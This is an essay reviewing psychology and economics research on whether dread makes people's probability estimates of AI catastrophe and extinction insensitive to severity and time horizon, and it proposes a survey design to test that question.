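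In one of the best-known experiments on feeling and probability, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001, *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*) asked 40 participants to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite movie star. When participants were certain to get what they chose, 35% chose the kiss. When they had only a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that outcomes that evoke strong feelings, which they call affect-rich, lose less of their appeal when they become improbable.

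In another of their experiments, participants said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. The median price to avoid losing the money was $1 when the probability was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For the shock, the prices were $7 and $10. The 99-fold increase in probability raised the price 18-fold for the money but by less than half for the shock. Similarly, in a 1975 experiment, the heart rates of people waiting for a shock were about the same whether its probability was 50% or 100%.

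Hsee and Rottenstreich then turned from probability to quantity in *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004). They distinguish valuation by calculation, in which people respond fairly steadily to size, from valuation by feeling, in which people respond to whether something is present but hardly to how much of it there is. In one experiment, they asked for donations to save either one panda or four. People offered nearly twice as much for four as for one when dots represented the pandas, but about the same for both when they saw cute pictures of pandas.

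In 2002 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when a possible outcome arouses strong emotion, people attend to how bad it is and not to how likely it is. He called this probability neglect, and he worried that it would lead frightened citizens to demand costly protection against very improbable dangers. The critics of p(doom) have a similar suspicion, but they accuse AI forecasters of inventing a probability, not of disregarding one they were given.

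### What happened when others repeated the experiments

*Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a project that tested 28 psychological findings in many laboratories, repeated the kiss experiment with 7,218 people, about 180 times the original number. It did not reproduce the original result. 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was improbable, a small difference in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction. This is the only replication listed for the 2001 paper in FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a public atlas of replications run by a network of researchers that promotes open science. The entry lists no replication of the electric shock experiment, which comes closer to the fear of a disaster.

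The 2004 paper has held up a little better. Its entry in the FORRT atlas, *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, lists one replication, by Feldman and Tam in 2021, with a mixed outcome. They repeated an experiment that compared a gift of music books with a gift of cash, and found that the value of the gift mattered less for the books, as the theory predicts. The effect was tiny, explaining about 1% of the variation in answers, compared with 2% in the original. The atlas lists no replication of the panda experiment.

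Stronger evidence comes from *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014), which compared each person's choices about medical side effects with the same person's choices about money. Rottenstreich and Hsee had compared separate groups of people and matched the outcomes by their average price. In the 2014 study, forty students in Basel first stated how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects, such as fever, insomnia and memory loss. They then chose between pairs of drugs, for example one with a 15% chance of fever and one with a 10% chance of insomnia. They also chose between gambles with the same probabilities, in which they could lose the amount they had said they would pay to avoid each side effect.

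A person who weighs outcomes by their probabilities should make the same choice in the money version as in the side-effect version, but the students reversed their choice 46% of the time. In the money version, the choices of 60% of them best fitted multiplying each loss by its probability, and 5% seemed to avoid the worst outcome whatever its probability. In the side-effect version, the choices of 30% best fitted multiplying by probability, and 45% seemed to avoid the worst outcome. The pattern was similar but weaker when 80 other students chose between hotel amenities, which are pleasant.

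In a third study, 96 students had to click on boxes to see the outcomes and probabilities. In the money version they opened each kind of box about 5.5 times per choice. In the drug version they opened the outcome boxes 4.5 times and the probability boxes 4.0 times. Strong feelings made people look at probabilities less, but they still did so nearly as often as they looked at outcomes, so "probability neglect" is too strong a term.

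Studies using other materials have also found reduced sensitivity to probability. In *Money does not stink*, people gambled with unpleasant smells and with the money they would have paid to avoid them, and they were less sensitive to probability when gambling with the smells. *Feeling the numbers* (2014) gives the example of a $100 voucher for a romantic dinner, where people care less about the probability than they do with a voucher for an electricity bill. Overall, the evidence suggests that feelings weaken people's response to probability when they choose between unpleasant outcomes. The evidence for pleasant outcomes is weaker, and the one large replication contradicts it.

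### Prices and choices are not probabilities

All of these experiments gave people a probability or a quantity and observed how much they would pay or what they would choose. In a survey about AI risk, people estimate the probability themselves. Someone who ignores a 10% risk of insomnia when choosing a drug could still report correctly that the risk is 10%, and could understand that it is higher over a year than over a week.

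The insensitivity may well carry over. If a person can only arrive at a probability by consulting her feeling, and the feeling comes from an image of the disaster, her number should not depend on anything the image leaves out. But a question about likelihood also directs attention to time. Most people know that more can happen in a century than in a decade, whereas few have a view on what saving a bird is worth. *Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment* suggests a result between the two. It reports that people who evaluate by feeling can rank things but have little sense of how far apart they are, which helps to explain their insensitivity to scope. Such a respondent might give the century a higher probability than the decade, but by an arbitrary margin, such as 12% against 10%.

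A direct test would have to vary or measure feeling, vary the severity or the time horizon, and ask for a probability. No published experiment appears to do all three. The claim that feeling produces flat probabilities is therefore an extrapolation from findings about prices and choices, and a critic who reads a flat p(doom) as a sign of emotion relies on it.

### Raising every answer or flattening them

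Two older experiments did vary feeling and ask for judgments of likelihood, though at a single severity and horizon. In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a newspaper-style account of a tragic death and then estimate how often many kinds of misfortune happen. The story raised the estimates generally, including those for risks unrelated to the story. A happy story lowered them by a similar amount. Soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues ran an experiment with a national sample of Americans, published in 2003. People led to feel fear gave higher estimates of risk than people led to feel anger. The theory behind this second result rests on experiments from 2001. When researchers repeated those experiments, the theory's predictions held for people's optimism overall but failed for negative events taken alone.

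In both experiments fear raised the level of the answers. Flattening would be a change in their slope, meaning how far they move when the question changes. Pachur and colleagues used a formula, common in research on risky choice, that has a separate number for each effect. It is easiest to read in terms of odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

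odds(w) = δ × odds(p)^γ

In their work, p is the probability a person sees and w is the weight she gives it when choosing. To apply the formula to surveys, let p be the probability a respondent would give after careful thought and w the one she states. In the formula, δ sets the level and γ sets the slope. If γ is 1, the odds she states all differ from the odds she would give after careful thought by the same factor. As γ approaches 0, her answers converge, and at 0 they are identical.

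Suppose careful thought would lead her to estimate 1% for ten years and 10% for a century. The table shows the answers she would give if feeling affected them in different ways.

| Effect of feeling | Ten years | A century | Horizon ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Higher level (δ = 3, γ = 1) | 2.9% | 25% | 0.12 |
| Flatter slope (δ = 1, γ = 0.25) | 24% | 37% | 0.66 |
| Flatter slope, lower level (δ = 0.19, γ = 0.25) | 5.7% | 10% | 0.57 |

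A flatter slope pulls every answer towards 50%, so it raises small probabilities even if the level stays the same. If a frightened person says 25% and a calm one says 10%, a researcher who asked only about the century can't tell whether the level is higher or the slope is flatter. Answers can also be flat without any of them being alarming, as the last row of the table shows. Tripling the odds raises the ratio slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, so a small rise in the ratio does not by itself show flattening.

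If fear adds ten percentage points to every answer, 1% and 10% become 11% and 20%. The gap is still nine points, but the ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.55. A researcher who compares differences will see a higher level, and one who compares ratios will see a flatter slope, so researchers should choose the measure before they see the answers. Ratios suit this test better, because beliefs about timing and danger imply particular ratios.

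Experiments on choice have found both effects. In Pachur and colleagues' two studies of side effects, γ was lower for side effects than for money, meaning people's response to probability was flatter. γ for hotel amenities did not differ from γ for money. In *Music-evoked incidental happiness modulates probability weighting during risky lottery choices*, 41 participants chose between lotteries while they listened to happy music, sad music, random tones or nothing. Happy music changed the level of the probability weighting curve but not its slope.

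The results of these experiments may differ because the feelings came from different sources. Psychologists call a feeling integral when it comes from the thing a person is judging, and incidental when it comes from elsewhere. The side effects evoked integral feelings. The music was incidental, and so were the tragic deaths in Johnson and Tversky's experiment when participants judged an unrelated risk. Incidental feelings may mainly change the level, while integral feelings mainly change the slope. This is a guess from a handful of experiments with different methods, but it matters for anyone who wants to induce fear in a test. A frightening film about sharks might raise every estimate of AI risk without flattening the slope, even if the affect heuristic is right about people who dread AI.

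### Predictions

If dread of AI produces flat answers, a researcher should find the following:

1. **Flatter answers among the more worried.** People who dread AI more should have horizon and severity ratios closer to 1. The comparison is fair only between people with similar beliefs, since the worried may also expect powerful AI sooner, which justifies a higher horizon ratio.
2. **Flatter answers for vivid events than for control items.** The same person should give flatter answers about AI killing people than about something dull with the same structure, such as a country switching off half or all of its landline telephones within ten years or a century. If her answers about telephones are just as flat, dread is not needed to explain the ones about AI, and noise or a habit of rounding may be enough.
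3. **Flattening when fear is induced.** People who have just read a frightening account of an AI disaster should give flatter answers than people who have read a calm one with the same information. If the account raises all the answers but leaves the ratios roughly where they were, fear can explain why estimates are high but not why they are flat.
4. **Added points when people see every version.** Respondents who answer all the questions together should adjust for a longer period by about the same number of points whether the question is about catastrophe or extinction. Respondents who reason from the arrival of a powerful AI should change both answers by about the same factor.

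## Checking whether people feel extinction as worse than a lesser catastrophe

Dread alone would produce flat answers only if people dreaded extinction and a lesser catastrophe about equally. No published study appears to have measured dread of both in the same people. The nearest evidence comes from research on people's moral judgments of how bad extinction would be compared with a disaster that some people survive.

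### Parfit's comparison

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before it, and Parfit asked whether the step from peace to 99% dead is larger than the step from 99% to 100%. He guessed that most people would say it is. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was "very much" larger.

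Parfit's reason was the length of the future. The Earth will remain inhabitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If all of that possible history were a single day, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second. Humanity could still have the rest of that history after a terrible war, but not after extinction. Parfit expected two groups with very different values to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mourn the lost happiness, and people who care most about science, art and moral progress would mourn the lost future achievements.

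Someone who counts only deaths will disagree with him, because on that measure 99% is almost as bad as 100%.

### How Schubert and colleagues tested the guess

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess on 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and Oxford students. They first checked whether people think extinction is bad. Of 183 Americans, 78% said it was, and on average the 183 felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent it (6.0 on a scale of 1 to 7).

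In the main experiments, participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Schubert and colleagues used "no catastrophe" instead of "peace" because "peace" has pleasant associations, and "catastrophe" instead of "nuclear war" because they had no reason to specify the cause. They lowered 99% to 80% to make it more plausible that humanity could recover. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Those who chose the second and third counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

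In Britain, 1,251 people each saw one of five versions, chosen at random:

- **Control.** The three outcomes as above.
- **Zebras.** The catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras. Schubert and colleagues expected people to feel less for individual zebras than for individual humans.
- **Sterilisation.** Nobody dies, but 80% or 100% of people can no longer have children.
- **Reminder.** The control version, plus a request to consider the long-term consequences. The text adds that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people and go on to a long future, but would have no future if everyone died.
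- **Utopia.** If humanity survives, even after losing 80%, it goes on for a very long time without war, crime or depression. If it dies out, all human knowledge and culture disappear with it.

They repeated all five versions with 855 Americans. The students saw only the control and utopia versions, as did a separate group of 71 people who named reducing existential risk as the most important cause. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

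| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

As Parfit guessed, most of the general public (about four in five people in both countries) thought that the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead was the larger one. Every other version raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad, although in the American sterilisation group the increase fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

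These shares leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in an unexpected order, between 8% and 22% of each group from the general public and 34% of the students in the control group. In *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a talk on the British results, Schubert (2018) advised against reading much into such answers, since online surveys always produce some puzzling ones. But some of these people may have sincerely held the views they reported. A person could think that a ruined world full of grieving survivors is worse than an empty one, and if her probability estimates were based on dread, she might rate the catastrophe as more likely than extinction.

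### Why the answers moved

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate death and suffering, because they feel strongly for the victims, and neglect the long-term consequences unless something draws their attention to them. The zebra and sterilisation versions weaken that feeling, and the reminder draws attention to the future. People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how well someone resists the first answer that comes to mind, were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert suggests that laypeople's views on the matter may be "relatively unstable", partly because most people have not thought much about it.

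The reminder told participants which consideration to keep in mind, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The utopia version changed several things at once by promising a wonderful future, guaranteeing recovery from the 80% catastrophe and spelling out what extinction would destroy. Schubert said in his talk that this manipulation was very strong, and that a weaker one might have persuaded fewer people.

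### How much worse extinction can be without being "uniquely bad"

It's tempting to read the control result as showing that most people find extinction and near-extinction about equally bad. The answers show less than that. Let b be the badness of losing 80% of humanity and e the badness of extinction, both measured from no catastrophe. A participant who thinks the step from no catastrophe to 80% is the larger one believes that:

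b > e − b, and therefore e < 2b

The respondent thinks extinction is less than twice as bad as losing 80% of humanity. She would give the same answer whether she thought it was 1.9 times as bad or 1.01 times as bad. If she counts only deaths, it is 1.25 times as bad.

The difference matters if people's probability estimates depend on how bad they find the outcome. Suppose, crudely, that a respondent's stated probability is proportional to badness, and that she gives 10% to a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity. If she counts only deaths, she will give extinction 12.5%. If she is in the majority but values the future somewhat, she could give it as much as 20%, and if she finds extinction uniquely bad, she will go higher. All of these answers are incoherent. She would give the two outcomes about the same probability only if she found them almost equally bad.

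The choice of 80% matters too, since the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold for a catastrophe is the death of only 10% of humanity. For someone who counts only deaths, going from no deaths to 10% is a much smaller step than going from 10% to everyone, so she would call extinction uniquely bad even if she cared nothing about future generations. If the catastrophe killed more than half of humanity, she would give the opposite answer. The majority that Schubert and colleagues found might therefore disappear if they replaced 80% with 10%.

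But participants who ignored the numbers, and pictured much the same scene of mass death for 80% as for 100%, would also have chosen the step from no catastrophe to 80%. The control version can't distinguish them from participants who counted deaths, but a version where the lesser catastrophe kills 10% could. Participants who counted deaths would switch to the step from 10% to 100%, while those who responded to the picture would keep choosing the first step. Only the latter would feel the death of a tenth of humanity and the death of everyone as much the same, which the dread explanation of flat answers depends on.

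### Whether the majority made a mistake

Schubert and colleagues describe people as neglecting the long-term consequences, which suggests an oversight, but the majority may have different values from Parfit. Many people think an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who are never born lose nothing. On that view, a catastrophe is bad because it harms people alive now, and one that kills 80% of them does most of the harm that extinction would. A person who holds this view and chooses the step from no catastrophe to 80% dying has answered correctly by her own values.

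Her values can also explain the other results. If she doesn't much mind individual zebras dying, most of the loss is the end of the species. The immediate harm is likewise smaller when people are sterilised rather than killed. Beliefs about the future could matter too, because losing a mediocre future is less bad. The 183 Americans expected the future, if humanity survives, to be about as good as the present, and those who expected it to be better also judged extinction to be worse (a correlation of 0.51). On average, they were close to neutral on whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence.

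The reminder is harder to explain this way. It contained little that participants could not have worked out themselves, yet it roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, from 23% to 50% in Britain and from 19% to 39% in the United States. People with settled values should not change their answers because they are reminded of the future. Some participants may have learned something from the reminder, though, if they had assumed that civilisation could never recover from losing 80% of its people and so saw near-extinction as almost as final as extinction. After reading it, half of the British participants still judged the step from no catastrophe to an 80% loss to be the greater one, as did about a quarter of those promised a utopia.

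Later research gives some evidence that people care about more than present victims. In a conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, participants preferred a humanity that lasts longer with fewer people alive at a time, for example one million people for 300,000 years, to a shorter one. Concern for present victims would not produce that preference.

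### How laypeople rank the prevention of extinction

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) extended the work with five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China. In three samples, between 66% and 70% of participants said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, and fewer than 10% said it would be good. The strongest reasons Americans gave were the loss of all human progress and the duty to protect future generations, which both concern more than the immediate victims, and the pain of those who die.

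Asked about extinction alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. When another American sample ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Participants also disagreed more about its rank than about any other issue's. The low rank doesn't mean that people felt little about extinction, because they may have doubted that anyone could do much about it, or thought that people who are suffering now should come first. Coleman and colleagues say they did not examine the second possibility closely.

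They also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve top priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, far above respondents' own estimates of its probability. In a later experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Their median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% among those who had not considered the city. Considering the smaller disaster first made people take more account of size, but the threshold only halved, even though the world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city. The comparison made no detectable difference to how people prioritised extinction against other issues.

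Neither the city experiment nor the ranking includes a disaster that kills most but not all of humanity. Coleman and colleagues suggest that future researchers compare the risk of such a disaster with the risk of extinction. Schubert and colleagues reproduced their main result in several samples, but no other team appears to have published a replication.

### From badness to probability

People can find two events about equally bad, such as dying in a plane crash and dying in a car crash, and still know that one is much more likely. Evidence about badness is therefore relevant to flat probability estimates only if judgments of badness reflect how much dread people feel and people use that dread to estimate probability, as the affect heuristic suggests. Schubert and colleagues did not measure dread, and their participants saw all the outcomes side by side, unlike someone asked a single question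 about extinction.

One of Coleman and colleagues' experiments provides weak evidence that people give an outcome a higher probability when it is worse. Some participants were taught expected value reasoning for 10 to 15 minutes, in which people estimate how likely an event is and how much harm it would do, then multiply the two. The training should not have changed anyone's view of how likely extinction is, but the trained group's median estimate of the probability of extinction this century was 5%, compared with 12% for the untrained group. Perhaps the horror of extinction raised the untrained group's estimates, and the training taught people to judge likelihood separately from harm. But the training also included an example of an unlikely volcanic eruption, which may have lowered the trained group's estimates. Untrained Americans in two of the other studies also gave a median of 5%, so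 the untrained group's 12% may have been unusually high.

Dread could also lead people to give extinction and a lesser catastrophe the same probability even if they dread extinction more. Suppose a respondent would, on careful thought, give 10% to catastrophe and 5% to extinction, but her greater dread of extinction doubles the second figure. She will then say 10% to both. Finding that people dread extinction more would therefore not rule out dread as the cause of flat answers. A researcher would need to know how much dread adds to each estimate.

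Investigators at the Oregon Research Institute (ORI) began a project in May 2025 that may supply some of the missing measurements. According to ORI's *The End of the World*, they plan nationally representative surveys and experiments on public views of human extinction and the global catastrophes that might lead to it, and will examine how those views relate to affect.

Most people whose p(doom) figures circulate in public are not laypeople, and they probably have more in common with the 71 participants devoted to reducing existential risk. In the control version, 24 of the 28 in that group who ranked the outcomes as expected found extinction uniquely bad, meaning more than twice as bad as losing 80% of humanity. If their probabilities followed their judgments of badness, they would rate extinction as far more likely than near-extinction, so their estimates would rise with severity instead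 of staying flat. A critic could reply that they believe extinction is worse because of an argument about the future, while they picture the same scene and feel the same dread as anyone else. That may be true, but then judgments of badness are a poor guide to dread in the people whose estimates the critic wants to explain.

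## Designing a test of sensitivity to severity and time horizon

Nobody appears to have tested whether dread makes probability estimates less sensitive to severity and time horizon. But researchers have tested whether prices respond to size and whether forecasts respond to time, and both kinds of study can help in designing a test for AI risk.

### The scope test in economics

Economists use contingent valuation to put a price on things nobody buys or sells, such as a clean coastline. They describe the thing in a survey and ask people how much they would pay for it. A scope test varies how much of the thing the survey offers and checks whether people would pay more for a larger amount.

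The survey about nets over oil ponds was a scope test. People would pay about $80 on average whether the nets saved 2,000 birds a year or 200,000. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) ran it for Exxon, which expected lawsuits over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and report it in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. They recruited 1,205 shoppers at two Atlanta-area malls and gave each shopper one of three versions at random, which differed in the number of birds saved. They excluded people who named no amount, people who wrote $0 as a protest and a few with extreme answers, which left 281 to 288 for each version. The median answer was $25 in all three.

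The answers varied so widely, with standard deviations between $132 and $187, that the $8 gap between the averages for 2,000 and 200,000 birds is compatible with a true difference anywhere from about −$21 to +$37. We therefore can't conclude from the survey that people ignored the number of birds completely, only that saving a hundred times as many birds raised the average answer by less than half.

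The questionnaire's wording may have contributed to the weak response to the number of birds. It also gave the birds as a share of the region's 8.5 million waterfowl: "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent". Respondents who relied on the percentages would have seen little difference. Early interviews also showed that people sometimes answered a different question from the one asked. Some worried that children might fall into the ponds, and others estimated what a programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them. Desvousges and colleagues reworded the questionnaire to prevent this. Designers of AI surveys should also interview people first, because some may be thinking of job losses when the researcher means mass death.

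The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether contingent valuation surveys were reliable enough to measure environmental damage. In 1993 the panel said it would judge a survey unreliable if its answers responded inadequately to the scope of the damage. Many researchers took this to mean that the price given for the larger amount must be higher by a statistically significant margin. But the panel had asked for an adequate response, not a statistically significant one, as Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) point out in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*. In 1994 the panel added that a survey fails if its estimates are "implausibly unresponsive".

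Economists still disagree about how large a response is adequate. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, found only three studies where the size of the response could be judged, and concluded that it was too small in all three. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, replied that Desvousges et al. had misread their study, which was one of the three. John Whitehead continued the argument in *They doth protest too much, methinks* (2024), defending himself against eleven alleged mistakes.

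One proposed measure is scope elasticity, the percentage change in price divided by the percentage change in the amount. An elasticity of 1 means doubling the number of birds doubles the price, and 0 means the number has no effect on the price. For the bird survey it is about 0.02. According to Lopes and Kipperberg, some economists accept any elasticity reliably above zero, while others want at least 0.2 or 0.5. If the number of birds rose a hundredfold, an elasticity of 0.2 would raise an $80 price to about $200, and 0.5 would raise it to $800.

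We don't know how much more a person ought to value 200,000 birds than 2,000, so we can't say which standard is right. Probabilities are easier to judge, because a researcher can compare the ratio between a respondent's estimates for two time horizons with the ratio implied by that respondent's beliefs about powerful AI.

### The Assad experiment

In early 2012, rebels were fighting the government of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. Barbara Mellers, a psychologist who ran a large forecasting project with Tetlock, asked its participants how likely Assad's regime was to fall. One randomly chosen group gave a probability for the next three months and another for the next six. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report the results in their 2015 book *Superforecasting*.

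Mellers ran the experiment separately with ordinary forecasters and with superforecasters, a status the organisers gave to the top 2% of participants (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016, *Developing expert political judgment*). The last column of the table shows the three-month probability implied by each group's six-month answer if the hazard rate is constant. For ordinary forecasters this is 1 − √(1 − 0.41), or about 23%.

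| Group | Three months | Six months | Three months, under a constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 40% | 41% | 23% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 13% |

The superforecasters' 15% is close to the 13% that a constant hazard rate implies, but the ordinary forecasters' 40% is far above the 23% it implies for them. The ordinary forecasters' answers imply that the regime had a 40% chance of falling in the first three months but, if it survived those, less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three. For the superforecasters, the figures are 15% and about 11%. A government that holds out for three months may well have become safer, so a modest decline in risk makes sense, but such a steep one is hard to explain.

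Kahneman had predicted that forecasters would be insensitive to the period. He expected them to weigh the arguments for and against the fall of Assad's regime, such as the defections and his loyal core of troops, and to give a number that reflected the balance. This would be attribute substitution without dread, because forecasters would be judging the strength of the arguments instead of the probability for each period. Someone who finds the case for AI catastrophe moderately persuasive could also say 10% for every period. A test that measured only whether estimates stayed the same across periods could not distinguish this person from someone who is frightened.

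The example is extreme. On other questions that Mellers and colleagues studied, ordinary forecasters did respond to the period, though less than they should have. The experiment also can't show what made the superforecasters different, because they had been chosen for accuracy and then worked together in elite teams, as *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes.

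### Choosing who answers which questions

Economists call a within-subject comparison an internal scope test and a between-subject comparison an external one. Mellers used separate groups, so none of the superforecasters could see that another group had a different deadline, which makes their performance more impressive. But with separate groups, a researcher can't calculate a ratio for any individual. If the average answer is 10% for a decade and 10% for a century, the researcher can't tell which respondents would have given the same answer for both, so they can't check whether those people were more worried or expected powerful AI sooner.

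Asking everyone every question solves this problem but encourages people to keep their answers consistent. Their answers may also depend on whether they know the options in advance. Lopes and Kipperberg cite a study by Bateman and colleagues in which people who knew about all the options beforehand responded to scope, while people who learned about them one at a time did not always.

One design can combine most of the advantages of between-subject and within-subject comparisons. Every respondent answers all the questions, one per screen, and a computer randomly chooses which question comes first. Respondents don't yet know that more questions will follow, so their first answers form a between-subject comparison, and the complete set gives each person's ratios. After the last question, respondents see all their answers together and may revise them. The researcher keeps both the original and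 revised answers, because someone who leaves four identical answers unchanged after seeing them side by side, and can explain why, may well hold beliefs that justify them.

### Choosing the severity levels and horizons

The severity levels should be far enough apart for respondents to notice the difference. The deaths of 10% and 100% of humanity are easier to tell apart than 80% and 100%, and the 10% level also allows comparison with the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys. The bird survey suggests giving absolute numbers too, such as "more than 800 million people". A third level, at half of humanity, would show whether estimates fall steadily as severity rises or only at the last step, but it would lengthen the questionnaire, and tired respondents are more likely to repeat their earlier answers.

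Respondents must also see the events as nested, so that every extinction counts as a catastrophe. Someone who reads "AI kills at least one in ten people" may imagine only disasters with survivors, and could then give extinction the higher probability without making an error. If AI gradually sterilised humanity, it might never kill a tenth of the people alive, so a careful respondent might count that as extinction but not as catastrophe. The catastrophe question should therefore explicitly include every case in which humanity dies out, quickly or slowly.

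Ten years and a century are useful horizons because the ratio of ten-year risk to century risk differs greatly between the earlier examples, from about 0.1 with a constant hazard rate to about 0.8 with the early arrival of powerful AI. Each question should give the end date as well as the length of the period, so that respondents don't have to interpret "this century" or "within a decade".

It would help to add a question about the next twelve months. Many people can defend nearly equal risk estimates for ten years and a century by saying that powerful AI will probably arrive within the decade, but very few believe it will almost certainly arrive within a year. If someone gives it an 80% chance of arriving within ten years, spread evenly, the chance for the coming year is 8%. Her twelve-month estimate should then be about a tenth of her ten-year estimate, and her timeline can't explain giving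 the same answer to both.

### Asking about the arrival of advanced AI

The researcher could ask respondents to suppose that an AI capable of killing everyone already exists, and to give the probability of disaster over different periods after that. Disagreements about when such an AI will be built would then no longer affect the answers, and the remaining differences would show how quickly each person expects disaster to follow. But this is not the question behind most public estimates, and imagining such an AI may itself be frightening.

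It seems better to keep the main questions unconditional and to ask the respondent separately when she expects the AI to arrive and how dangerous she thinks it would be. Asking beforehand keeps her from inventing a timeline to fit her numbers, but it may prompt her to reason about timing, which makes flat answers less likely. Asking in a short survey a week earlier avoids both problems reasonably well, especially if the survey mixes these questions with others about science and technology.

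The main survey can still include one conditional question, the earlier one about a worldwide ban until 2050.

### Choosing the order and the answer format

The first question may influence answers to the rest, because people often start from their first number and adjust it. Randomising the order stops this effect from always favouring the same question, though it doesn't remove it. Researchers can then measure the effect by comparing, for example, respondents who began with extinction in ten years and those who began with catastrophe in a century. The twelve-month question should still come last, because its very short deadline would draw attention to time.

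People may also give quite different figures depending on the answer format. A typed percentage is familiar and easy to compare, but many people type only whole numbers. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.2% over ten years and 1% over a century may type 1 for both. A "1 in N" format makes small probabilities easier to express, but some people find it confusing that a larger N means a smaller risk. A reasonable compromise is to let people type a percentage with decimals and immediately show them the equivalent, such as "1 in 500" for 0.2%. The researcher shouldn't offer ready-made options such as 1%, 5% and 10%, because people could then be unable to record a difference they believe in.

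### Choosing control items

Landline telephones, the earlier example of a control item, are a weak choice because many people are nearly certain that their country will switch them off within a century. Their answers would cluster near 100%, leaving little room for them to vary. A better control is an event that people consider possible but not likely, such as plant diseases destroying at least a tenth, or all, of the world's banana plantations.

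Asteroid impacts are a useful second comparison because their hazard rate is nearly constant. Someone who fears an impact can't justify giving the same probability for every time horizon by saying that the danger will arrive soon or pass. If strong feelings flatten probabilities, people who dread asteroids should give more similar answers across horizons than people who don't. However, the true risk is so small that people who round it to 0% or 1% will appear insensitive to the horizon for that reason alone.

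### Measuring worry and inducing fear

Asking "How worried are you about AI?" mixes feeling with belief, because people who think a disaster is likely have good reason to worry. The researcher should ask about the feeling itself, for example how much dread a person feels when imagining AI killing everyone, from 0 (none) to 10 (as much as they have ever felt). A separate question should cover a disaster that kills one in ten people, since dread can explain flat answers only if the two disasters evoke similar feelings. These questions should come after the probability estimates, because asking them first would encourage people to consult their feelings when estimating. A general dread rating in the earlier survey, hidden among other topics, can't have been influenced by the respondent's own estimates.

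Even a strong correlation between dread and flat answers would leave the cause uncertain. It can help to randomly assign half the respondents to read a frightening account of an AI disaster and the other half a calm account of the same events. For example, both accounts could describe an AI taking control of a city's water supply and engineers failing to regain it. The calm version reports this as an accident investigator would. The frightening version follows a mother who turns on the tap, gets no water, and hears her neighbours begin to scream.

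Neither account should give a date or a probability, because people could reasonably use that information in their forecasts. Both should stop before the death toll becomes clear, so that neither makes one severity more vivid than the other. After the probability questions, respondents should say again when they expect powerful AI to arrive. If the frightening account led them to expect it sooner, a higher horizon ratio would partly follow from their new beliefs. They should also report how much dread they feel, because the experiment has not tested the effect of fear if the two groups felt about equally frightened.

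### Analysing the answers

The researcher should decide on the measures and the rules for excluding participants before seeing any data. Lopes and Kipperberg list the choice of which answers to exclude among the factors that can change a scope test's result.

The **median individual ratio** is the median of everyone's horizon ratios, which is the ratio of a typical person. Dividing the group's median ten-year answer by its median century answer can give a very different figure. The table shows two invented groups of five people.

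| Person | Group A: ten years | Group A: century | Group A: ratio | Group B: ten years | Group B: century | Group B: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1 | 1% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1% | 1% | 1 | 2% | 10% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 2% | 20% | 0.10 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 1 | 20% | 60% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 30% | 30% | 1 | 30% | 90% | 0.33 |
| Median | 2% | 20% | 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.33 |

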